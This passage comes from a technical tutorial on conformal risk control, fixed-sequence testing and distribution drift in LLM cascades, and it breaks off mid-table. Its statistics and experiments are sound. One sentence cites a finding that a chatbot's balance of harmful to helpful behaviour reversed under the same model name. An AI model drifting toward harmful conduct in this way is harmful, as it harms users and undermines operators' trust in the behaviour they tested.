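With 1,000 calibration messages and α = 3%, the count can be at most 29, since 30/1,001 is just under 3% and 31/1,001 is over it. The same threshold can be found from the wrong calibration answers alone, by listing them from most to least confident and setting the threshold just above the thirtieth.

The guarantee follows from the same rank argument as coverage. When one new message is added to the 1,000, the cascade accepts a wrong answer to it only if that answer is among the 30 most confident wrong answers of all 1,001. If the messages are exchangeable, the new message is as likely as any other to have one of those 30 answers, so the probability that the cascade accepts a wrong answer to it is at most 30/1,001.

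As with coverage, this is an average over calibration sets. The accepted-error rate for one fixed set follows a Beta distribution with parameters 30 and 971. For the middle 90% of calibration sets, the true rate is between 2.2% and 3.9%, or about 217 to 393 wrong accepted answers a day against a limit of 300. An operator who wants 90% confidence that the threshold in use meets the limit can allow at most 22 wrong accepted answers in the calibration set instead of 29.

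In the running example, the current threshold produces an accepted-error rate of 2.4%, so a typical calibration set would contain 24 wrong accepted answers. The operator could loosen the threshold a little under the average guarantee, but would have to tighten it to have 90% confidence that the error rate is within the limit.

### Why the loss must be monotone

A loss is monotone if tightening the threshold never increases it on any query. The accepted-error loss, which is 1 when the cascade accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, is monotone.

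Angelopoulos and colleagues state the general theorem for exchangeable data and a monotone loss between 0 and 1. Suppose the operator could also label the new query and chose the loosest threshold that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 queries within α. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the new query would be at most α. Because its label is actually unknown, the "+1" in the formula counts its loss as 1, the maximum. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never increases a monotone loss.

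The last step fails if the loss is not monotone. *Conformal Risk Control* gives an example where the procedure's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum possible, whatever limit the operator chose.

Selective error is not monotone, as the earlier example of removing 100 correct answers showed. Rewriting the limit as an average loss does not fix this. If each accepted wrong answer has a loss of 1 − α, each accepted right answer a loss of −α, and each escalated query a loss of 0, the selective error is at most α exactly when the average loss is at most 0. But a stricter threshold can escalate a right answer, which raises its loss from −α to 0.

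*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two ways to force a loss to be monotone. The first replaces each query's loss at a given threshold with its worst value at that threshold or any stricter one. This keeps the finite-sample guarantee but is useless here, because a right answer has its worst loss, 0, when the cascade escalates it. The credit for right answers therefore disappears, and no threshold can pass. The second smooths the average curve instead of each query's loss, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) uses stability instead, bounding how far the fitted parameter moves when one example is left out.

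### Other errors under the same rule

Conformal risk control works for any bounded monotone loss, and two methods use it to bound quantities other than accepted errors.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) bounds the accuracy lost by not always using the large model. The small model scores every possible answer, and those within a distance λ of the top score form a candidate list. If the list has one entry, the system returns it. Otherwise, the large model picks from the list. A loss occurs when the large model would have been right but its answer is missing from the list. Increasing λ can only add answers to the list, so the loss never increases as λ grows.

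The method was tested on 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with GPT-4.1-nano as the small model and GPT-4.1 as the large one. Alone, the small model answered 55.9% of the questions correctly and the large model 83.3%. With a permitted loss of 10 points, the combination escalated 62% of the questions and reached 76.6% accuracy at about two thirds of the large model's cost. With a permitted loss of 25 points, it was about one point less accurate than choosing between the models at random for the same cost. The guarantee was met in both cases, so meeting it does not ensure efficiency.

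*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a router that chooses models before any of them has answered. It selects a set of models and bounds the probability that none of them would answer correctly when some model in the pool could. The selected models then vote. With a pool of seven open models, this raised one router's average accuracy over four benchmarks from 57.0% to 60.6%, and the best router's from 60.9% to 62.1%. The guarantee covers the set of models but not the final answer, because a correct model can be outvoted.

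### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

For selective error, the operator can treat each threshold as a hypothesis to test. Angelopoulos, Bates, Candès and colleagues developed this approach in *Learn Then Test*, and *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies it to cascades. The version called fixed-sequence testing works as follows.

1. Before looking at the labels, list the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest.
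2. At the first threshold, count the accepted calibration answers and the wrong ones among them.
3. From these two counts, calculate an upper confidence bound on the true selective error, at confidence level 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is at most α, move to the next threshold. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

The fixed order lets the procedure test many thresholds on the same data without the correction normally needed for the extra chances of a false pass. The procedure can end on an unsafe threshold only if it passes the first one on the list whose true selective error exceeds α, and the probability of that is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold meets the limit. This is stronger than the average guarantee of conformal risk control, but it requires independent draws from one distribution, not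 just exchangeability.

As Kotte points out, this argument does not assume that selective error falls steadily as the threshold tightens. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* criticises *Trust or Escalate* for relying on such an assumption, and Jung and colleagues do motivate that method by saying that the error is nearly monotone. But if the scan stops at the first failure, the guarantee holds even when the score orders cases badly. Bad ordering reduces the number of acceptances, because the scan may stop before it reaches a looser threshold that would have been safe.

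At δ = 0.1 and α = 5%, a threshold must accept at least 45 calibration answers to pass, even if none of them are wrong. A scan that starts with 20 accepted answers would stop immediately and certify no threshold. The operator can avoid this by choosing a starting threshold that accepts enough answers, as long as the choice depends only on the scores and not the labels.

### How the choice of bound decides the result

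Whether a threshold passes can depend on the confidence bound in step 3. In a calibration set of 1,000 messages from the running example, the current threshold would typically accept 660 answers, 24 of them wrong, for an observed selective error of 3.64%. The limit is 5%, and we want 90% confidence that the true selective error is within it.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of quantities between 0 and 1, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to the observed rate, where m is the number of accepted answers. With δ = 0.1 and m = 660, this adds 4.18 points and gives an upper bound of 7.8%, so the threshold fails. Kotte's version, which uses ln(2/δ), gives 8.4%.

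The exact binomial bound is the highest true error rate at which 24 or fewer errors in 660 answers would still have a probability of at least 10%. Here the bound is 4.8%, so the threshold passes.

| Bound at 90% confidence | Upper bound for 24 wrong of 660 | Most errors that would pass a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 7.8% | 5 |
| Exact binomial | 4.8% | 25 |

Hoeffding's inequality is so much weaker because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. The operator has no reason to use it when answers are either right or wrong. For graded errors, such as the share of fields a model extracted incorrectly, the binomial calculation doesn't apply, so other bounds become useful. Kotte compared three of them on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, with limits from 5% to 20%. Hoeffding's inequality certified a threshold in 51 cases,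 a bound that uses the observed variance in 72, and a test based on sequential betting in 80. So few cases were certified mainly because the models' error rates were far above the limits, as the escalation floor predicts.

Even with the exact bound, a safe threshold can fail by chance. In the running example, the current threshold has a true selective error of 3.6%, but it would fail on about four in ten calibration sets of 1,000 labels because they would contain too many errors. With 4,000 labels, it would pass about 99% of the time.

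The service has limits on both kinds of error, so the operator can run conformal risk control and fixed-sequence testing on the same calibration set and use the stricter threshold. Tightening the threshold never raises the accepted-error rate, and the fixed-sequence guarantee covers every threshold the scan passed. With 24 wrong answers among 660 accepted, the current threshold meets the 3% limit on average and the 5% limit with 90% confidence.

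### Fixed-sequence testing in a cascade of judges

Jung and colleagues tested the method on language models used as judges. Given two answers to the same prompt, a judge predicts which one people prefer. The cascade starts with Mistral-7B, a small open model, then escalates to GPT-3.5-turbo and finally to GPT-4-turbo. If none is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The error limit applies to the share of verdicts that disagree with the human majority.

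The judges' own probabilities were badly overconfident, so Jung and colleagues replaced them with a score called Simulated Annotators. To compute it, they show the judge a few examples of one person's past preferences and ask for a prediction, then repeat this for several people and average the results. For GPT-4-turbo, this roughly halved the gap between stated confidence and actual agreement.

Each experiment used 500 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, and was repeated with 1,000 random splits of the data. The results below are for pairs of summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement.

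| Method | Pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo alone, threshold set to 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo alone, threshold set from the observed error | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, threshold set by fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The middle row shows that an operator who picks the loosest threshold whose observed error meets the limit, without a confidence bound, misses the target about half the time. The cascade met the target in nine splits out of ten, in line with the guarantee at δ = 0.1, while the share of pairs it judged was only two percentage points lower. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, the cascade met an 85% target in 91.0% of splits and judged 63.2% of pairs. GPT-4-turbo gave only 17.5% of those verdicts.

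The savings depend heavily on how the score is computed. With five simulated annotators, the Chatbot Arena cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much and still judged 60.9% of pairs. Neither figure includes the cost of handling the unjudged pairs, which a service that must answer every query would also incur.

With three judges, Jung and colleagues divide δ by three and calibrate each judge on the examples that the earlier ones escalated. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it stays within α if all three do. This argument has a gap because the earlier thresholds come from the same calibration set, so the examples that reach the next judge are not quite a fresh random sample. The observed success rates suggest the effect is small in practice, but an operator who wants the full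 guarantee should use separate calibration data for each model.

### Escalation decisions for a batch of queries

A service that can delay queries can decide on a whole batch at once. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small model on a device (the edge) and a large model in a data centre (the cloud). Both models return prediction sets. Huang and colleagues call an edge set reliable if the cloud model assigns its answers a total probability of at least 1 − α.

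The method treats escalation as a multiple-testing problem. For each query, the null hypothesis is that the edge set is unreliable, and the system keeps the query at the edge only if it can reject that hypothesis. A false discovery is a query that stays at the edge with an unreliable set. The false discovery rate is the expected share of such queries among all those kept at the edge, and the method keeps it at or below a chosen limit δ.

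1. Run both models on reference queries in advance and record whether each edge set is reliable.
2. Use some of these queries to train a predictor of reliability that needs only the edge model's output. Keep the rest for validation.
3. When a batch arrives, mix it with the validation queries and rank them all by predicted reliability.
4. Remove queries from the bottom of the ranking one at a time. After each removal, use the remaining validation queries to estimate the share of unreliable sets in what is left of the batch.
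5. Stop when the estimate is at most δ. Keep the remaining batch queries at the edge and escalate the others.

For a batch of b queries and n validation queries, the estimate in step 4 is

(b/(n + 1)) × (unreliable validation queries left + 1)/(batch queries left).

With n = 500, b = 100, δ = 25% and 60 batch queries left, the procedure can stop if at most 74 of the remaining validation queries are unreliable. For a batch of one, the formula becomes (unreliable + 1)/(n + 1), the same rule as conformal risk control. This rule bounds only the probability that a query stays at the edge *and* has an unreliable set, the limitation Jin and Ren described for single queries.

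The guarantee is an average over batches, so the share of unreliable sets in any one batch can exceed the limit. It also treats the cloud model's probabilities as the truth. Like any agreement target, it therefore needs no hand labelling but misses mistakes that both models make. To bound selective error instead, an operator could replace "unreliable set" with "wrong answer" and use human labels, since the proof requires only exchangeability.

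Huang and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary confidence threshold in two experiments, each averaged over 200 random splits. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 categories, the edge model was overconfident. The ordinary threshold generally missed its targets, which ranged from 60% to 95% reliable sets, while the new method met all of them. On TeleQnA, which contains multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, the edge model was slightly underconfident. The ordinary threshold met its targets there but escalated far more than necessary. At a target of 75%, the new method cut escalations by about 60%, while its prediction sets were about 20% larger. A fixed threshold can thus escalate too little with one model and too much with another, and calibration corrects both problems.

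### Dividing the limit among three or more models

The operator of a longer cascade can divide the accepted-error limit among the models, as in Conformal Cascade. Sun and colleagues do this with CompCRC, which checks each model against its own part of the limit.

If the running example had a third model between the other two, the operator might allow 2% for the small model and 1% for the middle one. With 1,000 certification messages for each, the small model could have at most 19 wrong accepted answers and the middle model at most 9. Each count is over all 1,000 messages, including those that never reach the middle model.

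CompCRC uses separate data to choose thresholds and to check them. In the experiments, Sun and colleagues used 255 examples to construct candidate cascades, 1,000 to select one, and then 318, 318 and 384 to certify its three models. A model passes if (wrong accepted answers + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than its share of the error limit. If any model fails, the operator replaces the whole cascade with a fallback chosen in advance. This check doesn't need a monotone loss because the thresholds are fixed before certification.

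The guarantee bounds the average error of the complete procedure, in which a cascade that fails certification contributes no accepted errors. A certified cascade can therefore still exceed the limit. Suppose a cascade has a true accepted-error rate of 4% against a limit of 3%, and passes certification one time in ten. Its average contribution is 0.4%, which is below the limit, but its error rate exceeds the limit whenever the operator deploys it.

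Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of Llama-3.2-3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B on three benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). They report their main results at a limit of 45%, which allows up to 45% of all queries to receive a wrong accepted answer. The smallest limits that passed were 35%, 30% and 40%, far above the 3% an operator might promise. On all three benchmarks, using the middle model alone would have been better.

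| Benchmark | CompCRC accuracy | CompCRC relative cost | Middle model accuracy | Middle model relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 1.29 | 85.0% | 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 75.3% | 1.11 | 86.7% | 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% | 1.11 | 69.3% | 1.07 |

CompCRC was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate than certifying the cascade's total error in a single check, a difference of only two to six questions on each 300-question test set. Its cost was 30% lower on HellaSwag, about the same on GSM8K and 7% higher on MMLU.

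The MMLU certification and test questions may also not be exchangeable. The three models' accepted errors add up to about 40% of queries on the certification data, but only 16.7% on the test questions. Random samples of this size from one population should differ by a few points at most. The test questions seem to have been much easier, which happened to favour the method.

Checking each model separately shows the operator where a cascade goes wrong. At a limit of 30% on MMLU, for instance, the small model's error rate was almost twice its share of the limit and the middle model's was 2.6 times its share, while the large model's was well within its share. However, a cascade can fail this check even when its total error is acceptable. On GSM8K at a limit of 25%, the three corrected error rates added up to 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the large model's rate was 3.12%, above its share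 of 3.07%.

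## How drifting traffic breaks the target

Every guarantee so far assumes that the calibration examples and the live queries are exchangeable. An operator who calibrates on 1,000 messages in March and keeps the threshold until June assumes that a June message could just as well have come from the March sample. By June, customers may be asking about different things, the company may have changed its rules, and a provider may have updated one of the models.

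### What a frozen threshold does on new traffic

An operator chooses a threshold q so that, for about 1 − α of queries in the old traffic, the correct answer has a nonconformity score of q or less. The operator then leaves q fixed. The share of queries that meet this condition is the coverage, written F_old(q) for the old traffic and F_new(q) for live traffic. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, define the coverage gap as the absolute difference between F_old(q) and F_new(q).

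Scores can move a long way without affecting coverage, as long as they stay on the same side of q. With the earlier example's threshold of 0.85, raising many correct answers' scores from 0.2 to 0.6 would leave coverage unchanged, but raising the scores of just 5% of correct answers from 0.84 to 0.86 would lower it by five percentage points.

Coverage can also fall when hard messages become more common, even if no individual message becomes harder. Suppose the sets at that threshold contain the correct request type for 94% of routine messages and 74% of hard ones. Coverage is 90% when 20% of messages are hard, but drops to 84% when half are hard.

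With a confidence threshold t, the accepted-error rate rises if wrong answers become more common above t, or if the confidence of existing wrong answers rises past t. Right answers that cross t change the escalation rate and the selective error, but not the accepted-error rate.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) measured the effect on images. They calibrated classifiers on clean images for 80% coverage, then altered the appearance of the test images and added noise. The results below are averages over five runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

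| Noise level | Coverage | Average set size | Average set size if recalibrated on noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.9% | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 51.5% | 0.86 | 2.34 |
| 1.5 | 30.0% | 0.83 | 5.06 |

Coverage fell by 46 points between the first row and the last, but the average set size barely changed, so an operator watching only set sizes would have seen almost no sign of the drop. The same kind of noise was easier to notice on handwritten digits, where the average set shrank from 0.73 to 0.41 answers. At least 59% of those sets must have been empty at the highest noise level, and a one-answer rule would have escalated all the empty ones.

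### Two drifts in the running example

In the first drift, the share of hard messages grows from 20% to 50%, perhaps after a product launch, while the small model handles each kind of message as before. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of queries changes but the chance of error on a given query stays the same. The cascade now accepts 75% of the 5,000 routine messages and 30% of the 5,000 hard ones.

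The second drift is concept shift, a change in the chance of error on a given query. The mix and the small model's confidence scores stay the same, but the error rate among accepted routine answers rises from 2% to 8%. This could happen if the company reclassified some requests under a different request type without updating the model.

| Per day | Original traffic | Half the messages hard | Routine answers 8% wrong |
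|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6,600 | 5,250 | 6,600 |
| Wrong accepted answers | 240 | 375 | 600 |
| Escalation rate | 34% | 47.5% | 34% |
| Accepted-error rate | 2.4% | 3.75% | 6.0% |
| Selective error | 3.6% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Cost in units | 44,000 | 57,500 | 44,000 |

Both drifts push the service past both of its limits, 3% on the accepted-error rate and 5% on selective error. The first adds 13,500 units to the daily bill. The second reduces the accepted-error rate's margin by more than twice as much but adds nothing to the bill, because the cascade keeps accepting the same messages.

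If h is the share of hard messages, the accepted-error rate is 0.015 + 0.045h, which reaches its 3% limit when a third of the messages are hard. Selective error happens to reach its 5% limit at the same point, where the escalation rate is 40%. With the original mix, the accepted-error limit breaks once more than 3% of accepted routine answers are wrong, which is only one more mistake per hundred than before the drift. The selective limit breaks at 3.5%.

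### The total variation bound

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on how much coverage conformal prediction can lose when the data are not exchangeable. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The bound is

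lost coverage ≤ Σᵢ w̃ᵢ × d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)).

Here Z is the sequence of n calibration examples followed by the new query, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the new query swapped. R turns each sequence into its list of nonconformity scores. The operator chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example without looking at the data, and uses the weights to compute the threshold. w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by 1 plus the sum of all the weights.

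If the swap leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged, the distance for that example is zero. Under exchangeability, every distance is zero and the bound reduces to the ordinary guarantee. Standard split conformal prediction sets every weight to 1, so the lost coverage is at most the sum of the distances divided by n + 1, which is close to their average. If 400 of 1,000 independent calibration messages date from after an abrupt change, only the 600 older messages add to the bound.

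Lower weights on dissimilar examples tighten the bound but shrink the effective calibration set. If every weight is zero, no coverage is lost, but the prediction set contains every possible answer. For time series, *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) suggests giving recent observations more weight.

A simpler argument covers the usual case, in which all the calibration examples come from one population and the live queries from another. *C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds in training language models, bounds the loss of coverage by pairing queries. If the total variation distance between the two populations is ε, each live query can be paired with one from the old population so that the two are identical with probability 1 − ε. A prediction set can succeed on one and fail on the other only when they differ, so coverage falls by at most ε. For independent examples,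 the more general theorem of Barber and colleagues gives a bound of 2ε − ε², because each swap alters two positions in the sequence.

For the first drift in the running example, ε is 0.30 because 30% of the traffic has moved from routine to hard. At a 90% target, the pairing argument gives a lower bound of 60% on coverage for the new traffic, and the general theorem gives a lower bound of 39%. With the coverage figures assumed above, actual coverage is 84%.

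The pairing argument also limits how far the accepted-error rate can rise. Of the two drifts here, the one with the smaller distance raises it more. The first drift has a distance of 0.30, so the rate could rise from 2.4% to as much as 32.4%, but it rises only to 3.75%. In the second, the small model gets 360 out of 10,000 messages wrong that it used to get right. If nothing else has changed, the distance between the old and new traffic, counting each message together with whether the small model got it right, is only 0.036. The accepted-error rate rises by exactly that amount, 3.6 percentage points, to 6%.

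Xu and colleagues explain why this can happen. Total variation distance doesn't depend on where two score distributions differ, while the coverage gap depends on a single point, q. They instead use Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound is √(2LW), where W is that distance and L is the highest density of the old scores. This bound can also be loose: with L = 2 and an average movement of 0.01, it allows a gap of 20 points. Siahkali and colleagues assume that no score moves by more than a fixed amount. The gap is then at most L times that amount, or 2 points if L = 2 and no score moves by more than 0.01. But an operator rarely knows in advance that every score will move so little.

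*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the coverage gap averaged over all α from 0 to 1. The bound is easy to compute from samples of scores, but a service runs at one α, where the gap may be far from the average.

The total variation bound limits the loss of coverage, and Barber and colleagues prove a matching limit on excess coverage. They note that, without further assumptions, an operator can't know in advance whether coverage will be too high or too low. They also call their guarantee meaningless when the bound is extremely large. The problem is worse for small error limits because the bound is added to α. At a 3% limit, a distance of 0.03 already permits twice the intended error rate.

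Staying above the theoretical lower bound doesn't mean much either, because when the bound is very low, coverage can exceed it and still be far below the target. *C-GRPO* reports thresholds calibrated for 88% coverage on school mathematics problems, then tested on other datasets. Coverage always stayed above the bound, even on the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and the paper concludes that the thresholds are robust in practice. That result doesn't show that coverage stayed close to 88%.

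The distance depends on both the queries and their correct answers, so an operator needs labels from live traffic to estimate it. With those labels, the operator can count the wrong accepted answers directly. The bound is therefore best used as an argument that mild drift does limited harm, which helps explain why conformal methods often work on data that are not quite exchangeable.

### Sources of drift and documented cases

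The cause of a drift affects what the operator can do about it. Four kinds are worth separating, although real changes often combine them.

| Drift | What changes | Example in the service |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the mix of queries | more long, complicated messages |
| Changed class frequencies | how often each answer is the correct one | a recall triples the number of refund requests |
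| Concept shift | the correct answer, or the chance of error, for a given query | the company merges two request types |
| Changed models or prompts | the system that answers the queries | the provider updates the small model |

A forecast of the 2020 US presidential election gives a close example of *covariate shift*. To imitate an election night on which eastern counties report first, Barber and colleagues used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in Democratic votes in the other 1,957. At a 90% target, standard conformal prediction covered 74.3%. The two groups differ in demographics, but similar voters may also have behaved differently in the west, so the shift is probably not purely covariate. When a shift is purely covariate, the operator can compensate by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe.

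*Changed class frequencies* can upset both the position of the threshold and the order in which a cascade escalates queries. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues trained a small and a large image classifier on versions of CIFAR-100 in which some categories had 500 pictures and the rest had 50. They then tested the cascade on a set where all 100 categories were equally common. They also trained a small network to predict, from the small model's output, when the large model would be right and the small one wrong, and compared this network with ordinary confidence.

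Jitkrittum and colleagues show that escalating by the small model's confidence is optimal when confidence ranks queries in the same order as the expected gain from escalation. With 500 training pictures in every category, a trained escalation rule gained little or nothing over confidence. When only 50 or 25 categories were well represented, the trained rule was clearly more accurate at the same escalation rate. The larger classifier handled the rare categories better, and the trained rule learned to escalate them. The shift in category frequencies had disturbed the order in which confidence ranked queries. The comparison covered the threshold's whole range, so recalibrating the threshold could not have recovered the lost accuracy.

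The closest real case of *concept shift* is a record of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999. Barber and colleagues predicted the transfers from prices and demand at 3,444 points in time, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 85.2%, compared with 89.9% when they shuffled the same data. The transfers were noisier in the middle of the period, so prices and demand predicted them less well. The method updated its threshold at every step using all past observations, but coverage still fell short because the older, quieter data had the same weight as the newer data.

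*Changes to models and prompts* can alter both the errors and the confidence scores, even if customers send the same messages. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less likely to reason step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task, so an update can also leave a threshold stricter than necessary.

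Using the same model name doesn't protect the operator from such changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 under the same model name twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Settings and prompts matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant in March and April 2026 to three changes in the product around the model: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and an added instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop. Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's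 tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

Faults in the serving infrastructure can have the same effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded responses in August and early September 2025. Early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

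A change to the large model doesn't affect the accepted-error rate, but it does affect the answers users get. If the large model's error rate on escalated messages in the running example rose from 5% to 10%, its wrong answers would rise from 170 to 340 a day, and end-to-end error would rise from 4.1% to 5.8%. The service would still meet both of its limits.

### One shift, eight different outcomes

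Drift harms some predictors more than others. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, followed eight classification tasks from one supply-chain dataset through the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained gradient-boosted trees (models that combine many small decision trees) on records from before February 2020, calibrated them for 90% coverage on records from the first months of the pandemic, and tested them on records from after July 2020. Lee repeated each task with 50 random seeds.

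Across the pandemic, coverage on the payment-terms task fell from 90.8% to 13.7%. It fell by more than 71 points on two other tasks, predicting shipping conditions and the sales group, and by between 8.5 and 18.5 points on four more. On the sales-office task, it fell by about 0.1 points, to 99.9%. In a comparison that used only data from 2018 and 2019, the losses were between 6 and 143 times smaller.

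Lee also ran three standard detectors of distribution shift. All three signalled a shift on all eight tasks, so an operator could not have used the alarms to decide which threshold to replace. Their readings also had almost no relation to the damage (a rank correlation of at most 0.19). Part of the reason may be that the detectors were very sensitive. The alarm level for one of them, the population stability index, was 0.002, when the conventional threshold is 0.1. The test sets also had between 89,000 and 403,000 records, enough to make trivial differences statistically significant.

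Models that relied more heavily on their most important input tended to lose more coverage. On the shipping-conditions and sales-group tasks, that input was a document number, and only 2% of its values appeared in both the training and test data. The sales-office model also relied heavily on one input, but it had a second, the sales organisation, that stayed fairly stable. Across 16 tasks in nine domains, the correlation between reliance on one input and lost coverage was 0.85. On the eight supply-chain tasks, it was 0.83 for these models but only 0.43 for neural networks, so measuring this reliance is unlikely to identify which small language models are vulnerable.

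For a cascade, the most worrying result is that prediction sets shrank in the worst tasks, where the models had become confident and wrong. A one-answer rule would probably have escalated fewer queries as the answers got worse.

### What an escalation-rate dashboard can show

Measuring the escalation rate requires no labels, and most services already record it because it determines the bill. The rate responds to changes in the queries and confidence scores, but not to a change in the correct answers alone.

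This makes the escalation rate a good early warning of the first drift in the running example. With 10,000 independent messages a day, chance alone moves the rate by about half a percentage point, so a rise from 34% to 36% would stand out within a day. That rise would correspond to about 24% hard messages, well below the 33% at which the limits break.

But a rise in escalation does not always mean more errors. Suppose an update makes the small model more cautious, so that the cascade accepts 60% of routine messages instead of 75%, and 2% of those accepted answers are still wrong. Hard messages are unaffected. The cascade now escalates 46% of traffic, almost as much as in the first drift, but the accepted-error rate falls to 2.2% and selective error is 4.0%, both within their limits. An operator therefore can't tell from the escalation rate alone whether the cascade is exceeding an error limit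 or only spending too much.

Errors can also increase while the escalation rate holds steady. In the second drift, the rate stays at 34% while wrong accepted answers rise from 240 to 600 a day. Refining the dashboard wouldn't help, because the confidence scores haven't changed.

A falling rate can be the most misleading, because it looks like an improvement. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in lung cancer. A model trained on data from one source predicted which patients in another group would die within 24 months. If the prediction set contained only "no event", the system released the patient without human review, which corresponds to accepting an answer. All other patients went to a human reviewer.

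The new group had 123 patients, of whom 28 (22.8%) died within 24 months, a lower rate than in the original data. In each of 200 random splits, Li and colleagues used 31 patients to adjust the predicted probabilities to the new death rate, 31 to calibrate, and 61 to evaluate. They used pooled calibration, which sets one threshold for both outcomes, and targeted 90% coverage.

| Model using clinical data | Sent to review | Overall coverage | Patients who died within 24 months but were released |
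|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 100% | 91.7% | 0% |
| After the adjustment | 42.5% | 91.0% | 39.0% |

The adjustment more than halved the review workload and hardly changed coverage, but the system released 39% of the patients who later died. These patients made up about 9% of the whole group, so they account for nearly all of the 9% of misses that the coverage figure allows. The conformal guarantee still held because the calibration and evaluation patients came from the same group. The correction for drift caused the harm by moving the errors onto the released patients, which coverage averaged over all patients could not reveal.

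Among patients who died, separate thresholds for the two outcomes cut the share released to 1.7%, but only by sending 95.6% of all patients to review. At this target, the threshold for deaths needs at least nine deaths in the calibration set, but a sample of 31 patients contained about seven on average. Both before and after the adjustment, a second model based on scan features released about 41% of the patients who died. The audit covers one small group of past patients, so these rates may not be typical of medical triage.

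Cost figures can be just as uninformative as review rates. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tested a router that chooses one of three language models for each request and learns from a quality score after every answer. In one simulation, the quality of the middle model, Mistral-Large, dropped by about 18%, to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its price stayed the same and it kept responding normally, so only the quality scores revealed the drop.

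With a moderate budget, the router cut Mistral-Large's share of requests from 71% to 50% during the 608 requests that the fault lasted. The cut was small given that the cheapest model, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 0.79 and cost about an eighteenth as much. The router discounts old evidence gradually, with a memory of roughly 333 requests, so it relied on scores from before the fault for much of the episode. After Mistral-Large recovered, its share rose only to 54% by the end of the test.

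These conditions made a fault easier to detect, because another language model had scored every answer in advance and the router received each score without delay. In a cascade, nobody checks an accepted answer unless the operator arranges it.

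## Correcting the threshold with unlabelled traffic

The service in the running example records 10,000 messages a day, along with the small model's confidence in each answer. Without checking any answers, the operator can compare these records with the calibration set to see how the mix of messages has changed. If *only* the mix has changed (covariate shift), the operator can correct the threshold using the old labels.

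### Weighting the calibration examples

The standard correction is weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. It has three steps.

1. Give each calibration example a weight equal to how common its query is in live traffic divided by how common it was in the calibration traffic.
2. Compute the new query's own weight in the same way. Divide all n + 1 weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
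3. Sort the calibration scores from smallest to largest and add up their shares until the sum reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold. If the sum never gets there, the prediction set contains every possible answer.

The proof adapts the rank argument by making the new query's chance of having each of the n + 1 scores proportional to the weight of the example with that score, instead of equal for all of them. The new query's own weight replaces the "+1" in the ordinary formula.

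When half the messages are hard, a hard message has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a routine one has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A typical calibration set of 1,000 messages then looks like this at the current confidence threshold.

| | Examples | Weight of each | Total weight | Wrong accepted answers | Their total weight |
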